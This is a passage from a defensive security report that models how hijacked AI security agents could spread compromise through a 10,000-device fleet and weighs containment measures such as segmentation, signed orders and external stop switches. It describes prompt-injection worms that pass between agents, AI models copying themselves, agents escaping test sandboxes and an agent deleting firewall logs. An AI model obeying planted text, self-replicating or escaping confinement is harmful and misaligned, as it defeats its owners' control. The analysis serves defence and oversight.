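A scanning worm spends most of its time on its first few thousand infections. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can skip this stage by compiling a hit list of 10,000 to 50,000 probably vulnerable machines before releasing the worm. The first copy works down the list and passes half of the remaining entries to each machine it infects. Even if only 10% to 20% of the listed machines are vulnerable, the worm infects all of those within seconds. In the example with 300,000 machines, starting from 10,000 infected machines instead of one would cut the time needed to infect half of them from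 15 minutes to four.

In a simulation, a worm that made 100 scans a second, with a list of 10,000 machines and a way to avoid repeating other copies' scans, infected nearly all of 300,000 machines in about 15 minutes. A worm that scanned at the same speed without the list or the coordination took a little under an hour.

A worm with a complete list of targets doesn't need to search for them. Each copy passes a section of the list to the machines it infects. If every copy infects ten others, the worm can reach three million servers in seven rounds, which Staniford and colleagues estimated would take less than 30 seconds. The blog post *The math behind Flash Worms* quotes a 2004 paper by Staniford, Moore, Paxson and Weaver, who found that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time. In their new simulation, a single-packet worm with a complete list reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds.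 The simulation assumed an ideal worm, but a list probably also explains Witty's fast start.

A worm can also find targets in the files of the machines it has taken. Staniford and colleagues expected worm authors to favour peer-to-peer programs because each copy stores the addresses of other machines running the same software. A fleet of resident agents that communicate with one another would have the same weakness. An intruder who captured one agent would get a partial hit list, and one who captured the central server would get a complete list.

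### An illustrative fleet of 10,000 devices

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company has 10,000 devices, each with a resident agent that is allowed to probe the others. A hijacked agent contacts six other devices an hour, chosen at random, and each device it compromises starts doing the same.

If every contact succeeds, K is 6 per hour and half the fleet is compromised after ln(9,999)/6 hours, or about 92 minutes. Clark calculated a 37% success rate for the worm that Guan and colleagues built. At that rate, K is 2.22 per hour and half the fleet is compromised after about 4 hours and 9 minutes.

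An intruder who controls the central server can send orders to the agents directly, without needing them to contact one another. If the server can send an order to 100 devices a second, it reaches all 10,000 in 100 seconds.

| Time since the start | Device to device, every contact succeeds | Device to device, 37% succeed | Central push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 hour | 388 | 9 | 10,000 |
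| 2 hours | 9,421 | 84 | 10,000 |
| 4 hours | 10,000 | 4,182 | 10,000 |

CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million machines in the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it, a modest average of roughly 1,800 a second.

Six contacts an hour is harder to justify. In the longest chain that Air and colleagues recorded, an AI model made three successful copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or one every 54 minutes. At that pace, half the fleet would be compromised in a little over eight hours. Guan and colleagues' worm was much slower, taking about five days to reach half of 33 machines. That is equivalent to doubling about once a day, and at that rate it would reach half of 10,000 devices in about 13 days. Hijacked agents could plausibly spread faster than either, because their software and tools would already be on every device, but nobody has measured how much faster.

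The success rate is also uncertain. Across the models Air and colleagues tested, it ranged from 0% for GPT-5 to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6. With six contacts an hour, half the fleet would be compromised in just under two hours at an 81% success rate, and in about 26 hours at 6%.

Like a hit list, text that many agents read at once could let the intruder start with many devices instead of one. If 100 agents read the same hostile text in a shared log and obeyed it, half the fleet would be compromised in 46 minutes instead of 92, assuming every later contact succeeded.

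### Why the reproduction number does not apply to a central push

In a central push, the server sends the compromise directly to every device in the fleet. No device passes it on to another, so the reproduction number between devices is zero. The usual rule that an outbreak dies out when this number is below one therefore does not apply.

Counting the server as the first case does not make the rule apply. The server compromises 10,000 devices, which compromise no others, so the average over all 10,001 machines is just under one. The rule works only when each new case can cause more cases, and in a push the growth does not depend on how many devices are already compromised. The number compromised after t seconds is 100t, which grows linearly until the server reaches the end of its list.

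Cleaning individual devices would not stop a push either. Defenders would have to take back the server or cut it off. If they cleaned each compromised device after an hour on average, they would clean only about 140 during the 100 seconds. Even with the whole fleet compromised, they would clean fewer than three devices a second, and the server could retake them at 100 a second.

### Adding cleaning to the equation

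Cleaning matters much more when compromise passes between devices. The standard way to include it is the SIS model, short for susceptible, infected, susceptible, in which an attacker can retake a cleaned device. Let γ be the cleaning rate, so that a compromised device stays compromised for 1/γ on average. The equation becomes

da/dt = Ka(1 − a) − γa.

The share of compromised devices stops changing when the two terms on the right are equal, which happens at

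a = 1 − γ/K.

The reproduction number in this model is K/γ, the rate at which a device compromises others multiplied by the time it has to do so. If this number is below one, the outbreak dies out.

If defenders clean each device once an hour on average, the illustrative fleet has a reproduction number of 6 when every contact succeeds and 2.22 when 37% succeed. It settles at 83% compromised in the first case and 55% in the second. At 83%, defenders clean more than 8,300 devices every hour, and the same number become compromised. To end the outbreak by cleaning alone, they would need to reduce the average time between cleanings to less than 10 minutes in the first case and less than 27 minutes in the second.

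Cleaning has less effect on a fast outbreak than on a slow one. It delays the halfway point from 92 to 113 minutes if every contact succeeds, but from about four hours to nine if 37% succeed. It may also end an outbreak early, if defenders happen to clean the first few devices before they pass anything on. In this model, an outbreak from a single device has a γ/K chance of failing this way, which is 17% in the faster case and 45% in the slower one. An intruder who can try again will probably succeed before long.

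The reproduction number does not measure how fast an outbreak spreads. An outbreak with six successful contacts a day and cleaning once a day has the same reproduction number as the faster example and settles at the same 83%, but takes 24 times as long to get there.

### AgentWorm's epidemic projection

Zhang and colleagues used the SIS model to project how their AgentWorm would spread among 40,000 agents. AgentWorm is text that one OpenClaw agent persuades another to save and pass on. They assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per "interaction cycle" and used the success rates from their laboratory trials, 40% to 84% depending on the AI model. In the main scenario, 5% of the infected agents are cleaned in each cycle.

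The paper calls two different quantities a reproduction number. The first is the number of contacts multiplied by the success rate, which gives 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. This is how many agents one infected agent infects in a single cycle, so it is a speed, like K. The second is the spreading rate divided by the cleaning rate, after converting both to continuous time, and it comes to between 21 and 32. The outbreak lasts only if this second number exceeds one, and it is closer to what this report means by a reproduction number. A direct count gives even higher values, since an infected agent that survives for 20 cycles and infects 2.0 to 4.2 others in each would infect 40 to 84 in all if it kept meeting clean agents.

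The difference changes the conclusion in one of the paper's scenarios. With one contact per cycle, the average success rate of 63% and the 5% cleaning rate, the worm spreads to about 90% of agents, even though the per-cycle number of 0.63 makes it look as if it should die out. This happens because each infected agent has about 20 cycles to pass the worm on. The worm dies out only if the owners clean more than about 39% of the infected agents in every cycle.

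With five new contacts per cycle, the projection settles at 95% to 97% of agents infected under light cleaning, and at 37% to 58% if half are cleaned each cycle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning alone cannot contain the worm. That follows from their assumptions, but it depends heavily on the five new contacts per cycle, which the laboratory trials did not measure.

The paper also gives two estimates of the speed of spread for the most vulnerable model: near-total saturation in about five cycles, and near-final levels in seven or eight. If one agent is compromised at the start, the equation predicts that half the population will be compromised between the sixth and seventh cycles, so the slower estimate fits better. The time this takes depends on how quickly agents meet new partners. If they met five every hour, the outbreak would be over within a working day, but if that took them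 a week, the owners would have nearly two months to respond.

### How well the assumptions hold

#### Even mixing and network structure

In the logistic and SIS equations, any device is equally likely to contact any other. That was nearly true of Code Red and Slammer, which picked addresses at random, but it is rarely true inside a company.

Limiting which devices can contact each other can greatly slow an outbreak. Suppose the 10,000 devices stood in a line and each could contact only its two neighbours, still six times an hour. Only the two devices at the ends of the compromised stretch could reach uncompromised devices, so the stretch would grow by six devices an hour. Compromising half the fleet would take about 35 days instead of 92 minutes.

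Uneven contact makes it easier for an infection to persist. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviews earlier work on worms, including Kephart and White's finding that an infection persists only above a threshold set by the rates of contact and cure. In scale-free networks, where a few members have a very large number of connections, that threshold falls toward zero.

If 1% of the devices in the illustrative fleet make 303 contacts an hour and the rest make three, the average is still six. If devices also receive contacts in the same proportions as they make them, the busy devices are about 100 times as likely as the others to catch the compromise, and they spread it about 100 times as fast. With cleaning once an hour, the reproduction number rises from 6 to about 155. A real fleet may well have such devices, for example a file server or an agent that collects reports from all the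 others.

Compromise can spread between agents that have no direct connection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests personal AI assistants that have private memories and cannot message one another. A hostile instruction in a file enters one assistant's memory, and the assistant later writes it into a new file that another user's assistant reads. In the larger simulations, the instruction reached 60% to 80% of the agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight steps.

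Those results depend partly on a service run by the attacker. In the main version of the attack, the assistant sends each new file to this service, which inserts a fresh copy of the instruction so that the text does not degrade as it spreads. The speed also depends on how often people share files. In the lightest of the standard simulated workflows, an assistant received an average of 1.2 files from other assistants over the whole run, so it had little more than one chance to pass anything on. Agents in a fleet that constantly exchange findings would have many more chances.

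#### Constant rates

A fast worm slows its own spread by using up network capacity. After about three minutes, Slammer's copies were together sending more than 55 million scans a second, and much of the network could carry no more. If the total stayed near that level until all 75,000 machines were infected, each was by then averaging around 730 scans a second, less than a fifth of the early rate per machine.

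In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) argue that Code Red also slowed down. Their model lets K fall as the worm congests the network, and removes machines from the outbreak as people patch, filter or disconnect them. They estimate that Code Red had reached about 60% of vulnerable machines by 19:00 UTC on 19 July, whereas Staniford and colleagues' curve shows it reaching nearly all of them by then. Zou and colleagues chose their parameters to fit the data, so the good fit is weaker evidence for their model than it would otherwise be. But Code Red's scans did decline during the last hours of the day, which the logistic curve can't reproduce.

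A hijacked fleet could hit similar limits. AI-driven agents need computing power for every attempt, and if they all depend on one pool of processors, K will fall as more of them start attacking. Guan and colleagues' worm had this problem in its test network. The problem would not affect an order that can be carried out without running an AI model again.

#### The same chance at every contact

A success rate of 37% could mean that each attempt on any device has an independent 37% chance of working. In that case, a device that resists once will probably be compromised later, and the whole fleet is at risk. It could also mean that attempts always work on 37% of the devices and never on the rest, in which case the outbreak begins at the same speed but stops at 3,700 devices.

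Real fleets probably fall between these two cases. AgentWorm's repeated attempts succeeded less often than independent attempts would have, so some of the resistance persisted from one attempt to the next. An adaptive attack, like Guan and colleagues' worm, pushes the outcome toward the first case.

#### Cleaned devices that stay vulnerable

Zou and colleagues think the SIS model fits a single worm poorly, because people who clean a machine usually patch it too. If every cleaned device in the illustrative fleet became immune, the outbreak would end by itself. At the peak, 53% of the fleet would be compromised if every contact succeeded, and 19% if 37% of contacts did. The share compromised at some point would be 99.7% in the first case and 85% in the second, and this share matters more than the peak if the intruder only wanted to copy files.

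It is reasonable to assume that a cleaned agent is immune to being compromised again when the attacker relies on one software flaw that a patch can close. This assumption is less convincing when the attacker hijacks agents through text, because a cleaned agent may read and obey the same text again.

#### No human response

The times for the illustrative fleet assume that nobody notices the compromise and responds. In the device-to-device cases, the speed of a response would matter a great deal. If every contact succeeds, a team that halts the fleet after one hour loses 4% of it, while a team that takes two hours loses 94%. At the 37% success rate, either team would halt the fleet before the compromise spread widely.

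Defenders who still control the update server can also use its speed. If they sent out a working fix after one hour, it would reach every device in 100 seconds, and the number of compromised devices would grow from 388 to fewer than 460 in that time. Weaver and Ellis claimed that patch management has this advantage over worms, but it depends on having a fix ready.

A slow outbreak may go unnoticed for longer than a fast one. Staniford and colleagues describe "contagion" worms, which spread only when an infected machine would have contacted another anyway, and so produce almost no unusual traffic. Hijacked security agents could hide similarly, since their owner expects them to probe and message other machines. Companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. That is long enough for any of the device-to-device outbreaks in the illustrative fleet to spread through it, though not quite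 long enough for one that doubled once a day.

### What a resident fleet adds

How fast a worm spreads by breaking into devices depends on how quickly it finds other devices, how many of them it can exploit, and how often its attempts succeed. Attacking agents installed on every device could raise all three, because they can already reach other devices and have the tools to attack them, and any weakness in the agent is present on every device.

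How much compromised security agents speed up an attack depends on what the intruder already has. An intruder with a flaw like the one Slammer used, in a program that runs on every machine, could take over an internal network in seconds or minutes without using the agents, but such flaws are rare. The agents would help much more if the intruder had only a slow, AI-driven worm like Guan and colleagues'. Taking over half of a 10,000-device network would then perhaps take hours instead of about two weeks. Agents confined to their own devices would not give the intruder this speedup.

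An intruder who holds the central server gains almost nothing from attack tools inside the fleet, but the tools could help considerably against machines outside it. Suppose that the company's devices can reach another 10,000 machines belonging to suppliers or employees, and that 37% of contacts succeed. An attack from one device would take about four and a half hours to compromise half of the outside machines. If the intruder first captured the whole fleet by central push, 10,000 agents would begin attacking at once and would compromise half of the outside machines in about 30 minutes. With confined agents, the intruder could get a similar result only by supplying the attack software and getting it past any protection on the devices.

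## Which restrictions would contain a hijacked fleet

An owner needs to combine two kinds of restriction, because neither covers both ways a compromise can spread. Dividing the network and limiting contacts work well against spread between devices but do almost nothing about a compromise pushed from the center. Requiring two signatures on every order, or releasing updates in stages, helps against a central push.

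The calculations below use the example fleet of 10,000 devices. Each hijacked agent contacts six random devices an hour, and defenders clean each compromised device after an hour on average. Without further restrictions, an outbreak levels off with 83% of the fleet compromised if every contact succeeds, and with 55% compromised if 37% of contacts succeed.

### Agents confined to their own device

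The owner should enforce an agent's restrictions from outside the device, for example with a firewall that lets the agent reach only its server, because a hijacker with administrator rights could change any rule stored on the device.

Under confinement, the intruder needs another way to spread. In the longest chain that Air and colleagues recorded, an AI model copied itself about every 54 minutes. At that pace, with hourly cleaning, the reproduction number is about 1.1 and the outbreak levels off at 10% of the fleet. With the same cleaning, Guan and colleagues' worm, which doubled about once a day, would nearly always die out on the first device.

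The cost is that a central tester has to try out any passwords that a confined agent finds.

Confinement can also fail. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations always to run agents in a sandbox, but warned that an agent might find a weakness in it and get out (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). Many researchers at AI companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments that summer (Johnson 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). An agent that only inspects and repairs its own device has less reason to leave than one taking a hacking test, but it is harder to seal off because its repairs have to change the real machine.

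### Separate groups of devices

Segmentation divides a network into parts and blocks most traffic between them. Suppose the owner splits the fleet into three equal groups that cannot infect one another. Two thirds of each hijacked agent's contacts now fail, leaving two an hour. The reproduction number falls from 6 to 2, and the outbreak levels off with half of one group hijacked, or about 17% of the fleet. If only 37% of the remaining contacts succeed, the reproduction number is 0.74 and the outbreak dies out after reaching about four devices on average.

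This assumes that the agents keep wasting contacts on devices they cannot reach. A hijacker who noticed the boundary could direct all six contacts at devices inside the group. The table shows the share of the whole fleet that stays compromised in each case if the outbreak starts in one group and every permitted contact succeeds.

| Number of groups | Agents choose devices at random | Agents stay inside their group |
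|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 17% | 28% |
| 7 | Dies out | 12% |

The boundary between groups has to be almost perfect. With three groups and random contacts, about 1,700 hijacked agents make some 6,700 blocked attempts an hour. If a mistaken firewall rule let through one in a thousand, about seven an hour would succeed, and the other groups would soon be compromised too. A file server that belongs to two groups creates the same danger. So does a log that agents in every group read, because one hostile text in it could start an outbreak in all three groups, after which half the fleet would stay compromised.

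Segmentation does not limit a push from the central server, because that server has to reach every group. If the owner split the fleet into three equal groups and gave each its own server, an intruder who captured one server would control only a third of the fleet, but the owner would have three servers to guard.

Boundaries also stop attacking agents from testing the routes between groups that an intruder would most like to find. Even so, segmentation is well worth having against attackers who bring their own agents. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a 30 November alert about ARTEX and similar tools, recommends it alongside prompt patching and minimal permissions.

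### Limits on contacts per hour

*Throttling Viruses*, a 2002 paper by Williamson at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, proposed limiting a machine's contacts. Williamson observed that an infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, as fast as possible, while an ordinary machine makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it has used recently. His "virus throttle" lets a machine connect freely to familiar addresses but holds connections to new ones in a queue. A worm fills the queue almost at once, which reveals the infection.

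Twycross and Williamson reported in *Implementing and Testing a Virus Throttle* that the throttle stopped a real worm, a version of Nimda, in under a second. It keeps a worm from leaving a machine but not from entering it, so a company benefits only if many of its machines have the throttle.

Williamson told ITBusiness.ca that the limit was about one new connection a second, imposed either on the machine or in the network switch. That is 3,600 an hour, or 600 times the rate of the hijacked agents in the example. This limit would catch a fast-scanning worm like Welchia but would not slow the example outbreak.

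With hourly cleaning, the outbreak dies out if each hijacked agent makes fewer than one successful contact an hour. If only 37% of contacts succeed, each agent can attempt up to 2.7 contacts an hour.

The safe limit depends entirely on how quickly defenders clean devices. If devices stayed compromised for the ten days that companies typically take to detect an intrusion, the limit would have to be below one successful contact every ten days, which nearly forbids contact.

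A strict limit also removes much of the reason for having resident attackers. If each agent makes one contact every two hours, the fleet makes 5,000 an hour and tests each device about 12 times a day. But testing every device from every other device would take more than two years, so the owner would have to choose which pairs to test and might miss the one laptop from which a server is exposed.

The network switch is a better place than the device for a limit on new connections, because a hijacker with administrator rights could turn off a limit set on the device. Even at the switch, the limit would miss hostile text sent between agents already in regular contact. The owner would have to limit those agents' messages at the server that carries them.

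### Credentials that expire and cover little

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate released in May with CISA and other partners, recommends replacing permanent keys and passwords with credentials that expire when a job ends. The NCSC adds that a proxy, a program between the agent and the network, can insert the credential into each request so that the agent never holds it.

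Both measures work against a thief who copies a credential and uses it later. They are weaker against a hijacker who still controls the agent, because the agent can ask for new credentials or send hostile requests through the proxy.

The ConnectWise attack suggests that limiting how many clients a credential works for matters more than making it expire quickly. A credential that worked for only one client would have limited the intruders to that client's accounts. At their pace of one client every 3.8 seconds, a credential that worked for all clients would still have let them into about 950 clients' accounts if it expired after an hour, and about 240 if it expired after 15 minutes.

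The joint guidance describes a hypothetical case that closely fits a security fleet. A patching agent can write to any file on company devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow this. An agent that could write only to program files could not have deleted them.

The agencies also suggest splitting reading and acting between separate agents. A "Reader" would study suspicious files but have no power to change anything, and an "Actuator" would make changes without seeing the files. This is a sensible defense against prompt injection, although a hijacked Reader could still mislead the Actuator through its reports.

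Short-lived credentials need a service to issue them. If that service fails, the agents stop working, and if an intruder takes it over, the intruder can issue credentials for the whole fleet.

### Attack tools delivered for one task

The owner could issue attack tools like temporary credentials. The server would send an agent the tools for one named target, and the agent would delete them after use. If one agent in a hundred had tools at any moment, someone who hijacked an agent at random would usually find none.

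But a hijacker who did find the tools before the agent deleted them could copy them to each newly captured device, and the reproduction number would return to 6. An intruder who controlled the server could deliver the tools to every agent. Deleting tools also achieves less when the agent runs on a capable AI model, which could work out its own attacks, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. Closing the agent's route to the target after each test is probably more important than deleting the tools.

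*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, goes further and recommends "single-use infrastructure" where possible. The recommendation is meant for AI developers' training and testing, but it would also suit penetration testing. An owner could create a temporary virtual machine in the same part of the network as a group of laptops, attack from there, and then delete the machine. This would show what an intruder on that part of the network could reach, without equipping any laptop to attack. Confined agents would still have to look for passwords saved on each laptop.

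### Several models in one fleet

Agents that share a model can share a weakness, so the owner might run three different models, each on a third of the devices. If a hostile text works on only one model, just a third of the hijacked agents' contacts can succeed. The arithmetic is then the same as for three separate groups, and the outbreak settles at about 17% of the fleet.

The protection lasts only until the attacker writes a text for each model or finds one that works on several. It also depends on each device keeping to one model. Forrester recommends systems that support several models and choose between them for each task. That is good advice for quality and cost, but it may be worse for containment than using one model everywhere. If every device uses all three models at different times, a text that works on the weakest could eventually hijack any device.

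If each device runs only one of three models, some devices get a worse model, and the owner has to test all three. Mixing models doesn't protect against a central push if the agents all obey the same server.

### Two signatures on every order

Devices can refuse any order or update that two parties have not signed. Someone who captures the server or steals one signing key then cannot command the fleet. The joint guidance calls for signed commands and for checks that nobody has altered an agent's task. For high-stakes actions, it recommends both human approval and agreement among several agents. Agreement among agents is weak protection if they run the same model.

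If a thief has a 1% chance each year of obtaining each of the two keys, and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both in a given year is one in 10,000. But if both signers use the same sign-in service, one break-in might expose both keys, and the chance of losing both could be close to 1%.

Even two honest signers can approve a malicious update. The SolarWinds hijackers changed the software before the company signed it, and a second signer looking at the same finished file would probably have signed it too. To catch this, the second signer would have to build the update separately from the source code and compare the results. That is slow and expensive, but reasonable for software that controls thousands of machines. The source code also needs review, since both builds would reproduce anything malicious in it.

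Requiring two signatures delays urgent fixes, especially at night, and a lost key could leave the owner unable to update the fleet. Giving keys to three people and requiring any two of them to sign reduces both problems. Signatures do not stop prompt injection, however, because an agent can read hostile text while carrying out a genuine order.

### Updates released in stages

In the example, a central push reaches all 10,000 devices in 100 seconds. If the first stage covers 1% of the fleet, the push reaches 100 devices, then stops until the next stage. If somebody notices the fault before then, the other 9,900 never receive it.

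A staged release would have caught CrowdStrike's faulty file, which crashed machines almost immediately. Staging is less reliable against an attacker, who can make an update behave normally until it is installed on every machine. The SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for months, far longer than any company would wait between stages.

An intruder on the update server could skip the stages of a rollout, so the devices have to enforce them, for instance by requiring a new signature for each stage from someone who does not run the server. Emergency updates are a weak point because an owner will want a way to send them to every device at once, which an intruder could also use.

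Staged release works much better with confined agents than with attacking ones. If the first 100 devices carry hijacked attacking agents, those agents can start compromising the rest of the fleet while the update is paused for several hours to give people time to notice a problem. Even with hourly cleaning, they would compromise half the fleet in about 58 minutes if every contact succeeded.

The joint guidance also recommends phased deployment, by which it means gradually giving agents more access and independence. An owner could do this and still send every update to the whole fleet at once. The agencies' advice to keep a way to return agents to an earlier version known to work is more relevant to a bad update.

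### A stop command outside the fleet's channel

An intruder who controls the agents' command channel can block a stop command sent through it. The NCSC advises that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug", and that this may require restricting the agents' network access and cutting their connection to the AI model, as well as ending the AI process. In a fleet, network switches could block the agents' traffic and the sign-in service could cancel their credentials, even if hijacked agents ignored orders.

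A stop has to take effect quickly. With hourly cleaning and every contact succeeding, an outbreak from one device reaches about 150 devices after one hour and 6,000 after two. In a central push, a stop would have to take effect within 50 seconds to save half the fleet. People could not reliably act that fast, so the trigger has to be automatic. NIST and its partners recommend deciding in advance how to respond to particular situations and automating those responses. CISA's November alert recommends naming the people who may take containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested.

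A false alarm could trigger an automatic stop, and an attacker might cause one on purpose to remove the fleet's protection. The owner can limit the damage by keeping ordinary antivirus software running independently of the agents.

Stopping the agents does not remove anything the intruder has already installed. Cutting off the company's AI model would not stop a worm that brings its own model, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. A network-level stop could still keep such a worm from reaching more devices.

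### Current official advice

Government agencies have become more willing to recommend AI agents for defence, even as incidents have multiplied. In May the joint guidance still limited agents to low-risk tasks. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and extend the agents' powers only as confidence in the controls grew. Organisations following this advice would deploy an attacking agent late, if at all.

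The NCSC's August advice starts with the question of how much independence an agent needs. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency warned against relying only on safeguards built into the model and called for blocking network connections by default where possible. The NCSC calls the advice interim and expects it to change as evidence accumulates.

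The October practices from NIST and its partners are the most relevant to agents that misbehave without being hijacked. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that use such agents. The document tells organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their controls. It excludes actions caused by prompt injection from its definition of a "control incident", because somebody did instruct the agent. Owners of a security fleet have to prepare for hijacked agents as well as agents that misbehave on their own, so they can't rely on this document alone.

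The same agencies caution against using only AI to monitor other AI, according to Johnson. That advice will be hard to follow. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in tests, because there is so much data. A fleet of 10,000 agents would produce far more records than a company's security staff could read. People could still review the actions that matter most, such as changes to the fleet's permissions.

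Products leave many of these decisions to the customer. When Microsoft's Perception entered preview in August, customers still had to work out which actions needed human approval and how narrowly they could restrict each agent, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026). The NCSC said in its May guidance that an agent whose actions the owner cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

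### The compromised-user standard

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, proposes that a compromised AI agent should expose no more than a compromised user would. It thinks this requires strong access control, and suggests that organisations give agents the same roles they already give staff, with access to data adjusted as appropriate.

The standard depends on which user the owner compares the agent with. The employee who normally uses the laptop is a better choice than a penetration tester. An attacking agent might pass if compared with a penetration tester, but no company would want the equivalent of a compromised penetration tester on every laptop. Most security agents already fail the comparison with the employee, because they have administrator rights and the employee usually does not.

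An attacking agent could be contained if hijacked, provided it ran under the employee's own account, without administrator rights, stored attack tools or any exemption from monitoring. It could still search files for passwords and list the systems the account can open. These checks would be useful because an intruder who took over the account would probably do the same early on. But the agent could not repair much or prove that a software flaw lets an intruder into a neighbouring machine. It would be closer to a confined agent than to the attacking agents some people want on every device.

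A central tester needs more power than an ordinary user to prove that a break-in works, so it cannot meet the standard during a test. Its owner can limit the danger by using few testers, giving each a single target, and running tests while staff are watching. The NCSC similarly suggests keeping early experiments with agents to office hours.

Cisco Talos also recommends that a person or a separate AI model judge the consequences of an agent's actions without regard to its goal. This would help if a repair agent tried to delete something important. Judging an attacking agent this way is harder, because almost every successful action looks harmful if the judge ignores the purpose of the test. The judge would need at least the list of permitted targets, and a program that checks each action against that list might be more reliable than another model.

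Even if every agent met the standard, the fleet could still be dangerous. If one text hijacked 4,000 agents, the intruder would have the equivalent of 4,000 compromised users at once, more than most companies could cope with. The owner therefore also has to limit how many agents can read the same untrusted text or receive the same update before anyone has checked the effect.
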